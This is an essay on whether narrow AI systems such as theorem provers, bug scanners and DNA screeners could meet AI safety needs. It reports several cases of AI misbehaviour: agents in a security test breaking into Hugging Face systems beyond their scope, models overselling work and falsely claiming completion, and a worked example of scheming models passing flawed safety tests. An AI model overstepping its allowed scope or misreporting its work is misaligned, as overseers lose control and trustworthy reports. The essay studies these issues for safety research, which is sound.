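# Whether Narrow AI Systems Could Meet Strategic Safety Needs

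## What are the strategic safety needs, and what would count as a narrow system?

For most of its history, artificial intelligence meant programs that did one job, such as planning routes, filtering spam or playing chess. The leading AI companies now build general systems, in which the same model writes software, reads scientific papers and operates a computer. Many researchers worry that such systems could escape human control, or could help someone attack computer networks or engineer a pathogen. Others argue that general AI is needed for protection, because people alone cannot solve the safety research problems in time or hold off attackers who have AI. The alternative is to give that work to specialised systems, such as theorem provers, programs that scan code for flaws and models of proteins.

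### The claim that safety needs general AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this claim in *Existential Risks* (2002). He counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth speeding up because they reduce other dangers. He thought it could advise on policy and would shorten the time between the invention of dangerous self-replicating nanomachines and the arrival of defences against them.

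A recent version comes from Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, he calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wants powerful AI to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. He also wants an automated AI researcher to work on the alignment problem with his staff, and he doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how trained models generalise.

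Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common. Amodei (2026), the head of the rival company Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

Even if Pachocki is right that defence needs powerful AI, it doesn't follow that defence needs general AI. A chess program is extremely powerful at chess and useless at everything else. General AI would be necessary only if the defensive jobs were so varied or open-ended that no collection of specialised systems could do them, and Pachocki does not argue for that separately. He mentions that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but gives this low priority because automated alignment research and AI that improves itself seem more urgent. So the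 preference for general systems is partly a choice about where to spend effort, and other people could choose differently.

### Model, agent, scaffold, alignment

A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text, into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell what the model will do simply by reading them.

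A model on its own only produces answers. It becomes an agent when software called a scaffold carries out the step the model picks and returns the result so the model can pick the next one. This loop can repeat for hours. The scaffold also supplies tools such as a web browser, divides up the work and checks the results. A general agent pursues goals in this way across many domains with little human direction.

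Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether the system tries to accomplish its goal) from value alignment (whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar). An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between them, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki says the agents respected the boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned in other settings. Much of the appeal of narrow AI is that a system used in only one kind of situation has fewer unfamiliar situations to handle badly.

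### The five needs

Alignment research is the need closest to the claim. A typical task would be to find out whether a model behaves the same way when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A researcher has to devise and build situations that would reveal a difference, run the model through them many times, and decide whether an odd result is a fault in the model or in the experiment. Some parts of the work are much smaller. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a model that wrote critical comments on its own answers in a summarisation task. People with the comments found 50% more flaws, on average, than people without them.

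Verification means assessing whether a system works as its designers specified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it under a separate heading from deciding what the system is for. One verification task is to prove that the program running an AI model will always stop when an operator sends the shutdown command.

In both cyber defence and biodefence, a defender faces someone looking for a gap. In cyber defence, the task might be to find a flaw in a hospital's software before an attacker does and get the repair installed. The weights of powerful models need protection too. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a survey of AI applications that might reduce catastrophic risks, points out that good security would make it harder for powerful models to spread and for a rogue model to copy itself to outside computers. In biodefence,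 companies that make DNA to order need to screen each order for sequences that would help a customer build a pandemic virus. Health agencies need to detect the spread of a threatening virus early enough to contain it.

Decision support is the last of the five needs and the least clearly defined. A government might need an estimate, good enough to act on, of how likely it is that within a year AI systems will be able to run a serious cyberattack without human help. Forethought would add tools that help rival states or companies find an agreement they all prefer to racing, and AI inspectors that check compliance with a treaty without leaking what they see. (Diplomats also call this "verification", but it is different from checking a program against its specification.) Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power.

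### Three things people call narrow

A single software bug can show how loosely people use the word "narrow". A library is code that many programs share, and a network library handles messages from other computers. Suppose that every message begins with a number stating its length, and that the library echoes a message back by copying that many bytes, without checking how many actually arrived. An attacker can then send ten bytes, claim to have sent sixty thousand, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which may include passwords. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit. A vulnerability is called "zero-day" while the software's provider does not know about it, because the provider has had zero days to repair it.

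To find the bug, engineers could train a model only on source code in which experts have marked past flaws. Given a piece of code, the model would score each line. This is a narrow system in the strict sense, because it was built for one kind of task and cannot act usefully outside it. It may well catch the missing length check, since programmers often make that mistake. It could not write a fraudulent email or plan a break-in, but it would not be harmless, since an attacker could use its scores to look for targets. It would also miss bugs that cannot be found from the code alone. If the library's manual gives length in pairs of bytes while the code counts single bytes, only someone who has read the manual can see the error, and the model cannot read prose.

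Alternatively, the engineers could take a general model of the kind behind a chatbot and restrict it to this job. They would let it read the code and the manual, tell it to report flaws, and give it no internet connection and no permission to change anything. This is a narrowly used general model. It might catch the mismatch with the manual. But only the prompt, tools and permissions make it narrow. The same weights might also be able to write the attack, and whoever controls the settings can quickly lift the restrictions.

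Another option is to give a general model more freedom but place a narrow checker between it and the world. The model proposes a message that ought to trigger the bug. A test program sends the message to a copy of the library and records whether the library reads memory that it should not. If so, the bug is real, regardless of how the model found it. If not, the engineers have learned little, because another message might still work. The model can then write a repair and a mathematical proof that the repaired code never copies more bytes than arrived. A small trusted program called a proof kernel checks every step. This process is formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. The engineers have to trust the kernel and the specification, but they need not trust the model for the property being proved. The repair could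 still cause problems that the specification does not cover, such as cutting off half the library's users or introducing a new vulnerability in code outside the proof.

These arrangements support different conclusions when they succeed. If a model trained only on code finds the bug, defenders could do without general AI for this task. If a confined or checked general model finds it, defenders could perhaps do without a general agent, but someone still had to build the general model, which keeps its other capabilities. That is good news for people who mainly fear autonomous agents, but not for people who want the world to stop building general models.

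Some systems are hard to classify, such as a general model that engineers have trained further on security code. If the model can still plan a holiday or draft a persuasive letter, it is a general model in narrow use, whatever the product is called.

### Where the question comes from

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised an early form of the question in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity concerned with the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. He objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. Both a tool and an agent, as he described them, start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then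 displays that action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. He argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out.

Karnofsky's tool need not be narrow. He imagined a "tool-AGI", an artificial *general* intelligence that calculates and displays but does not act, and he thought it might help so much with the safety problem that earlier theoretical work would become irrelevant. His distinction is about autonomy (how many steps a system takes without a human decision), which is separate from breadth (how many domains it can handle). Anthony Aguirre's "Engineering the future", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, gives the example of an auction bidding program, which is both autonomous and narrow. Karnofsky also expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI, but that prediction has held up poorly. The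 models Pachocki describes operate computers and carry out research projects, and he expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", a proposal that restricts breadth directly. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure its reasoning covers nothing else. A model without an understanding of humans would be much worse at deceiving them. The restriction could still fail, because a model that stays within its sandbox could create other models that do not. But Hubinger thought the benefits of such a system, in medicine for instance, might be enormous.

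He was much less hopeful about using STEM AI for safety. He concluded that it is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot do alignment research, because its safety comes from not modeling humans, and aligning AI with humans requires modeling them. It might even make matters worse, since the technology it produced could make advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align. This is a serious objection to using narrow systems for alignment, but it applies only to research that requires modeling humans. Some alignment research may not, such as a proof about how a learning algorithm behaves.

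OpenAI's 2022 plan took almost the opposite view of what an AI for safety research should know. The company wrote that it needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that it expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. But it planned to build them from language models because such models already contain a lot of information about human values. By the definitions above, those are general models in narrow use. OpenAI also acknowledged that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case the plan would achieve little. A year later, OpenAI announced the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the word "narrower" does not describe very well.

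The policy idea behind this is differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in the same 2002 paper. He argued that people tend to get around bans on technologies with large commercial potential, but that they can influence the order in which technologies arrive, so they should slow dangerous ones and speed up protective ones. In biology that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of weapons. Forethought applies the idea to AI itself. Anyone who wants a protective tool sooner can assemble its training data, build its scaffold, secure computing power for it or remove obstacles to its use, usually without needing anyone else's agreement. When progress is fast, a lead of a few months may determine whether the defence exists before the attack does. The principle favours any technology that protects more than it endangers, whether or not it is narrow, and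 Bostrom's own list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence.

### Help, one whole need, or a whole strategy

The claim that narrow systems could do the safety work has three versions, which differ in strength. The weakest is that narrow systems can help. One scanner that finds real bugs is enough to show this, and Pachocki could accept it without giving up any part of his argument.

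It is much harder to show that narrow systems can fully meet a need. Cyber defence, for example, requires finding bugs, writing fixes, getting thousands of organisations to install them, and detecting intruders who still get in. People can do some of this work, so the fair comparison is between general agents and narrow systems used alongside human experts, without expecting perfection from either. A workable standard is that narrow systems meet a need if adding a general agent would reduce the remaining risk only slightly.

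The boldest claim is that an entire safety strategy could rest on narrow systems, without general agents. Eric Drexler, Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed something similar. Such a strategy has to cover all five needs on budgets that somebody will fund. It also has to answer the objection that attackers can strike in so many places that only a general defender could guard them all. What the strategy has to cover also depends on what other developers do. If every developer stopped short of more powerful general AI, much of the alignment problem would never arise, and less alignment research would be needed. If only the cautious developers stopped, their own systems would be easier to keep safe, but they would still face everyone else's. Pachocki's argument is hardest to answer in that situation.

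## Which safety tasks suit a narrow system?

Cyber defence includes repairing a known bug and driving an intruder out of a hospital's network. A specialised system might repair the bug well but be useless against the intruder, so it helps to assess each task separately. Three properties of a task matter most: verifiability (how easily and reliably someone can check an output), breadth (how many domains the task draws on) and autonomy (how many steps the system must take without a human decision).

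### Verifiability, breadth and autonomy

Verifiability matters partly because of how developers train AI. If a computer can score answers, a model can make millions of attempts and training can reinforce the ones that score well. Chess programs had this advantage because every game ends in a result. Without an automatic score, developers depend on human judges, who are slow and sometimes wrong.

Verifiability also matters after training, because an engineer who can test a repair doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on difficult or large tasks. A test that is easy to run catches both the overselling and the false claims of completion.

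Some outputs are easy to check in one direction only. When a scanner reports a bug, an engineer can try to trigger it, but no quick test can confirm that the code has no bugs.

For some tasks, the test that would show whether the work succeeded is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin of the UK government's AI Security Institute calls these tasks "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Testing a new drug on patients is very informative but might kill them, and a safe test in a petri dish may not predict what the drug does in the body. A company can test a trading model with pretend money before using real money, and a failure costs it only money. But nobody can deploy a superintelligent system to find out whether it is misaligned and then try again after a catastrophe. Griffin thinks alignment may have no test that is both reasonably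 safe and reasonably direct.

Whether developers can build a strictly narrow system depends on how broad the task is. A model may be able to learn how proteins fold from protein data alone. Forecasting elections is a broader task, because the result can depend on wages, a scandal or a candidate's health, and nobody can list in advance everything the training data should include. A broad task requires a general understanding of the world, which has to come from a human expert or a general model.

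A task needs an agent only if it requires autonomy. A scanner, for example, can report a flaw and leave an engineer to decide what to do. A system can also act alone without being general, as Aguirre's auction bidding program shows. But it needs breadth as well when a long series of steps leads to situations its designers did not foresee. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a task of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time unless something catches the errors along the way.

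A narrow task may suit a strictly narrow system. A broad task that leaves time for human decisions may suit a general model in narrow use, or human experts. Only a task that is broad and requires high autonomy calls for a general agent. Low verifiability alone is not a reason to use a general agent, because people who can't check a narrow system's answer can't check a general agent's either.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

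In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. They borrow two of their terms, "crisp" and "fuzzy", from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

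A narrow system can suit a task that is hard to define precisely. For example, it is hard to write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one immediately, so developers can train a narrow image classifier on pictures that people have labelled.

The difficult cases are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more judges helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all make the same mistake. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, so a model trained to satisfy physicists in 1880 would have learned to defend that belief. It took the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 to change physicists' minds.

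Alignment research contains several tasks of this kind. Researchers must judge how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour outside the test, how to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and which lines of research deserve more effort. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated work on such tasks to contain undetected errors.

### How people check alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how it can be checked. People can check some work by experiment, and one of his examples is the finding that language models became broadly misaligned after further training on insecure code. Another team can repeat the training, vary it and see whether the effect persists. People can check other work by formal methods, meaning mathematics and logic, with or without a computer. He considers these less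 central to alignment than experiments.

When neither method helps much, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, and his examples include identifying ways AI could become dangerous and designing an overall safety strategy. The label depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much original thought it took. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. Forecasts about the distant future do count, because they have a right answer but nobody can learn it in time to help those who have to use the forecast now.

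Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, since scientists have a good record of judging it. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements persist for generations. This problem affects both narrow systems and general agents, but he describes a possible way round it that favours general systems. People can judge the process that produced an answer as well as the answer. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and the reviews it passed. Similarly, if people can grade physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the next, which gives some evidence of how well it would do on the third.

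A general system that performs many checkable tasks provides more of this evidence than a system with only one. I think this is the best reason to want a general system for work that nobody can check directly. But the evidence is weak if the system behaves well only where it expects a check. Carlsmith also warns that this route may require much more powerful and general AI, which is more dangerous.

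### Twelve tasks

The ratings below are the author's judgements, and a reasonable person could set several of them a step higher or lower. The author assumes that a competent team has set up the task and can consult a human expert when there is time.

| Task | Verifiability | Breadth | Autonomy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a lemma (a small theorem used to prove a larger one) in formal language | High | Low | Low | A proof kernel checks every step, and the proof needs only mathematics. |
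| Screening a DNA order | Medium | Low | Low | Matches to known pathogens are easy to confirm, but making an unfamiliar sequence to see what it does could be dangerous. |
| Spotting a new virus in sewage samples | Medium | Low | Low | A laboratory can investigate an alarm, but a missed virus may go unnoticed for weeks. |
| Finding a bug | High for a reported bug, low for a clean report | Medium | Low | An input that triggers the bug proves it is real. Some bugs make sense only to someone who has read the manual. |
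| Patching a bug | Medium | Medium | Low | Repeating the attack shows whether it still works, but tests may miss side effects of the repair. |
| Writing a specification | Low | Medium | Low | Someone has to know what the users want in order to judge whether the formal statement matches it. |
| Labelling a model's internal features (patterns of activity that may stand for concepts) | Medium | High | Low | Researchers can test whether a label predicts when the pattern appears, but the concept could be anything from French grammar to fraud. |
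| Running a planned alignment experiment | Medium | Medium | Medium | Others can repeat the experiment, but many small choices affect what the result means. |
| Forecasting an election | High after the vote, low before it | High | Low | The result settles the question too late to help, and almost any event could matter. |
| Driving an intruder out of a live network | Medium | High | High | The defender may have only minutes, and the intruder chooses the next move. |
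| Choosing a research agenda | Low | High | Low | Nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found, but there is time for people to decide. |
| Judging whether a model is safe to deploy | Low | High | Medium | The direct test is deployment itself, and the decision draws on many kinds of evidence. |

The tasks involving the lemma, the DNA order and the sewage samples are the best suited to strictly narrow systems. Labelling features requires wide knowledge but few decisions, so a general model used only for that task suits it better. An AI system can collect evidence and criticise a draft when people are choosing an agenda or deciding whether to approve a deployment, but I see no good reason to let it make the decision while people have no reliable way to check its judgement.

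Only the intruder scores high on both breadth and autonomy. This supports Pachocki's concern about real-time defence, but gives general agents a smaller role than his argument suggests. The ratings depend on speed, though. A person can make every important choice if a laboratory runs one experiment a week, but if it runs ten thousand a day to keep up with a rival, the system will make most of the choices itself, and the autonomy rating for experiments will rise to high.

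### When the checker makes mistakes

When a task has a middling verifiability score, many of the outputs that pass the check can still be wrong. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, such as attempted proofs, and 5% are right. An automatic checker passes all the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. It accepts 50 right outputs and 19 wrong ones, so about 28% of what it accepts is wrong.

Now suppose the task is harder and only 0.5% of the outputs are right. The checker is as good as before, but because right outputs are rarer, it accepts 5 right ones and about 20 wrong ones, so 80% of what it accepts is wrong.

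In general, if a share p of the outputs is right, and the checker passes all of those and a share f of the wrong ones, then the wrong share of what it accepts is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

When only 0.5% of outputs are right, a checker can pass no more than about one in 20,000 wrong outputs if only 1% of the accepted outputs are to be wrong. A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. Two checkers that each pass 2% of wrong outputs, independently of each other, together pass 0.04% of them, and the wrong share of accepted outputs falls from 80% to about 7%. If both checkers pass the same wrong outputs, the share stays at 80%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms from bug-finding tools.

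Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They set Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, to work on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary language, left 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 (68.5%) wrong and 63 correct. If the checker had passed only 2% of the wrong answers, they would have made up about 17% of the total alongside the 63 correct ones, so it must have passed a much larger share.

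### What a proof kernel leaves open

A proof kernel makes this kind of error only if it has a bug. But the formal statement it checks a proof against may not express what people meant.

Similarly, only 13 of Aletheia's 63 correct answers addressed the problem Erdős had intended. In most of the other cases, the agent had misunderstood a convention or technical term, and sometimes the problem itself contained a mistake. In one case, the database had accurately copied a mistake from one of Erdős's own papers. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification can't help with any of these errors.

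The kernel leaves people much less to read. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the computer-checkable proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 for ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements a human had to inspect came to 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.3% of the total. But the statements relied on 218 definitions written specially for the release, and a specialist would have to compare each with its usual meaning. Four weeks later, people were still disputing one of the results.

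Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question, even in principle, because it would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version too. Neither of them is a mathematician, but the argument is old and I think it is right about formal checking. General models in narrow use can still help with this step, which a kernel cannot do. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that two general models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were asked to look for errors in 50 formal statements that the project's team had already written and reviewed. They found mistakes in 11, which the team confirmed and fixed. Nobody can be sure how many mistakes the team and the models both missed.

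Programs have the same problem as theorems. Suppose an engineer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because the engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a written requirement together with a program that might be faulty. The models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak or that copied the program's mistake, so a faulty program passed verification.

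*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) measured how good such specifications are by asking models to insert checks into correct programs. One open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.89 for valid syntax, 0.63 for writing checks that held when the program ran correctly, and 0.26 for completeness, because many of its checks were too weak to reject faulty versions. Today's best models are far ahead of this one and would presumably score higher, but it did much worse on the two measures that depend on what the program does than on syntax.

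Mistaken statements can also be more common among solved problems than among problems in general. *OEIS Open* (2026), a collection of open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, notes that a wrongly formalised conjecture is likely to be easier to settle than a correct one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that a prover settles 40% of those but only 10% of the rest. Of its 130 proofs, 40 (31%) would be about wrong statements, and the kernel would accept them all. The effect need not be this large. *OEIS Open* reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had settled and found none misstated.

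### Splitting a task into checkable parts

If a task is too broad or too hard to check, a team can try to split it into smaller tasks for narrow systems. This works very well in mathematics. A prover can work on each lemma separately, and the kernel then checks both the lemmas and the argument that combines them into the theorem. A bad split wastes effort but can't lead to a false theorem. Someone still has to think of the lemmas. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that this is often much harder than proving them.

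In other fields, splitting a question badly can lead to a false conclusion. A hospital might replace the question "Is our network secure?" with "Does each program pass the scanner?" Every program could pass while an employee gives a password to a stranger over the phone. Only someone who understands how attackers work, not just the software, will notice that the second question leaves something out.

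Combining the parts also takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, together they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

Passing many safety tests is much weaker evidence if the tests might share a flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and researchers give it ten tests. An honest model always passes, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in a thousand tries, so after ten passes the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.01%. If there is also a 20% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass, the chance after ten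 passes is about 2%, roughly 200 times as high. Researchers who overlooked the shared flaw would badly underestimate the risk, even if every test result were reported accurately.

Parts of a task that look well defined can also require judgement. When an AI system searches for bad behaviour in another model, it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happens. An expert can make five such decisions in an afternoon, but if every stage contains dozens, the expert either slows everything down or lets the system decide.

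Splitting a task can still help if people find each part easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for the hard judgements in alignment research.

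## Can AI built for mathematics advance the theory of alignment?

Proving theorems suits a narrow system about as well as any task does, so if such systems can contribute to alignment research at all, they should be able to help prove its theorems. This requires a good prover and alignment problems that someone has stated as theorems. Such problems are harder to find than good provers.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

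The best-known specialised prover is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a kernel can check. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one tactic rewrites the numbers as 2m and 2n, and another supplies m + n as the number whose double is the sum. A routine algebra tactic then proves the remaining goal, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

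Every step of a harder proof has a huge number of possible tactics, and most of them lead nowhere. AlphaProof handles this much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero handled chess. A neural network proposes promising tactics for the current goal and estimates how far away a finished proof is. A search program tries these tactics in Lean, which rejects any that don't apply. The program builds a tree of the resulting positions and spends most of its effort on the branches that the network rates highly. Some tactics split a goal into several, as in a proof by cases. Each of these goals needs its own proof, so the branch is only as promising as its hardest goal.

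When the search completes a proof, the kernel confirms it, and training makes the network more likely to propose the tactics that worked. Shorter proofs receive a higher reward.

AlphaProof needs many problems to practise on, and few existed in Lean. DeepMind had a version of Gemini, its general model, translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which yielded about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a statement AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Such errors matter much more to someone who wants the answer to a particular question.

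For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and learns from attempting them while it works on the original.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The contestants had nine hours in total, while some of the AI solutions took up to three days.

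AlphaProof is strictly narrow, since it works only in Lean. But DeepMind needed a general model to produce AlphaProof's training problems.

### General models have moved into mathematics

By late 2026, general models were doing a lot of research mathematics. Aletheia, the agent that worked through the Erdős problems, runs on Gemini. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's Codex found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean version and reviewed each other's work. The human author chose the questions and which results to keep, and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

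The mathematician Lionel Levine calls people who work with AI in this way "industrial" mathematicians, in contrast to "artisanal" ones, who prove theorems themselves, for other humans. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks both kinds to choose some of their problems for the good that solving them might do, and lists open problems in alignment theory for them to start on.

### What there is to prove

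A large part of this theory concerns how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges who is right. They proved a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge can solve only problems that take polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow too steeply with the size of the problem. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger because it limits the memory a solution uses but not the time.

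The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has. A dishonest debater with realistic limits can also break a false claim into so many subclaims that its opponent can't find the one that is wrong. To reduce this problem, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. One debater splits the problem into subclaims, the other gives each a probability, and the first uses those probabilities to pick which subclaim they examine next. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI system, which must prove its answer to a much weaker checker.

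The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on heuristic arguments about neural networks. A full proof that a network never does something terrible could be impractically long. A heuristic argument would instead estimate from the weights how often the network does so, treating quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. Mathematicians reason this way about how often two primes differ by two. To turn the method into a theory, researchers must define precisely what makes one heuristic argument better than another.

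Learning theory concerns which of the many functions that fit the training data a network will learn, and therefore how it will behave on new inputs. Agent foundations covers more basic questions, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or a belief, and how an agent should reason about other agents that may be reasoning about it.

### FairBot

The FairBot theorem belongs to agent foundations. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get nothing.

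Now suppose that the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then an extra blank line in the opponent's code would prevent cooperation. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a better program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proof has to use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers.

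When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "PA can prove that". The way the programs work gives

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Suppose PA could prove A ∧ B, meaning that both cooperate. Then it could prove B, so the first FairBot would cooperate, and it could prove A, so the second would too. Therefore

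□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

This shows only that they would cooperate *if* a proof existed. But PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Löb showed in 1955 that if PA proves □P → P for some statement P, then PA also proves P. PA therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate, so each finds a proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem seems to derive its conclusion from too little, but its proof is short. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA can prove L, then P". Suppose PA can prove L. Then it can also prove that it can prove L, and by combining the two it can prove P. By assumption, P is true if PA can prove it. So if PA can prove L, then P. This is equivalent to L, and PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it can prove L and therefore P.

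FairBot can't be exploited either. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true statements about what the programs do.

The original FairBot may search forever, because nothing limits the length of the proofs it looks for. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies a version that considers only proofs up to length k. Two copies of this version still cooperate once k is large enough. One of Levine's open problems is to find how large k has to be.

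### What AI has added so far

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) examines what happens when two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, play each other, a question that Critch and two co-authors left open in 2022. DupocBot is a FairBot with a limit on proof length, so it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

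Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa. The team's proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so the same swap turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of whatever DupocBot does. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

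The team also refuted an example in the 2022 paper and formalised the whole theory in Lean. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code, which came to about 159,000 lines over about two months. People designed the definitions, statements and overall structure. People and an AI agent both contributed to the proofs about particular pairs of programs. The team also used AI to check mathematical arguments, but not to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research. AI seems to have contributed far more to formalising the theory than to discovering it.

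In a similar project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, people wrote proofs for all 45 pairings of nine programs, and an automated AI pipeline then proved 40 of them again without help. This was a fair test of the pipeline, but it added no new theorems.

Specialised provers have achieved less so far. The company Axiom Math gave its system AxiomProver two theorems for the project *Agree to Disagree*. One was Aumann's agreement theorem, which is roughly that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. People then cleaned up the formal proof by hand. The theorem is decades old and comes from a field adjacent to alignment.

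Irving (2023) announced in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that he had himself written a Lean version of a later debate protocol, in which the debaters no longer need unlimited computing power. He called it "a fairly simple theorem" and a fun exercise.

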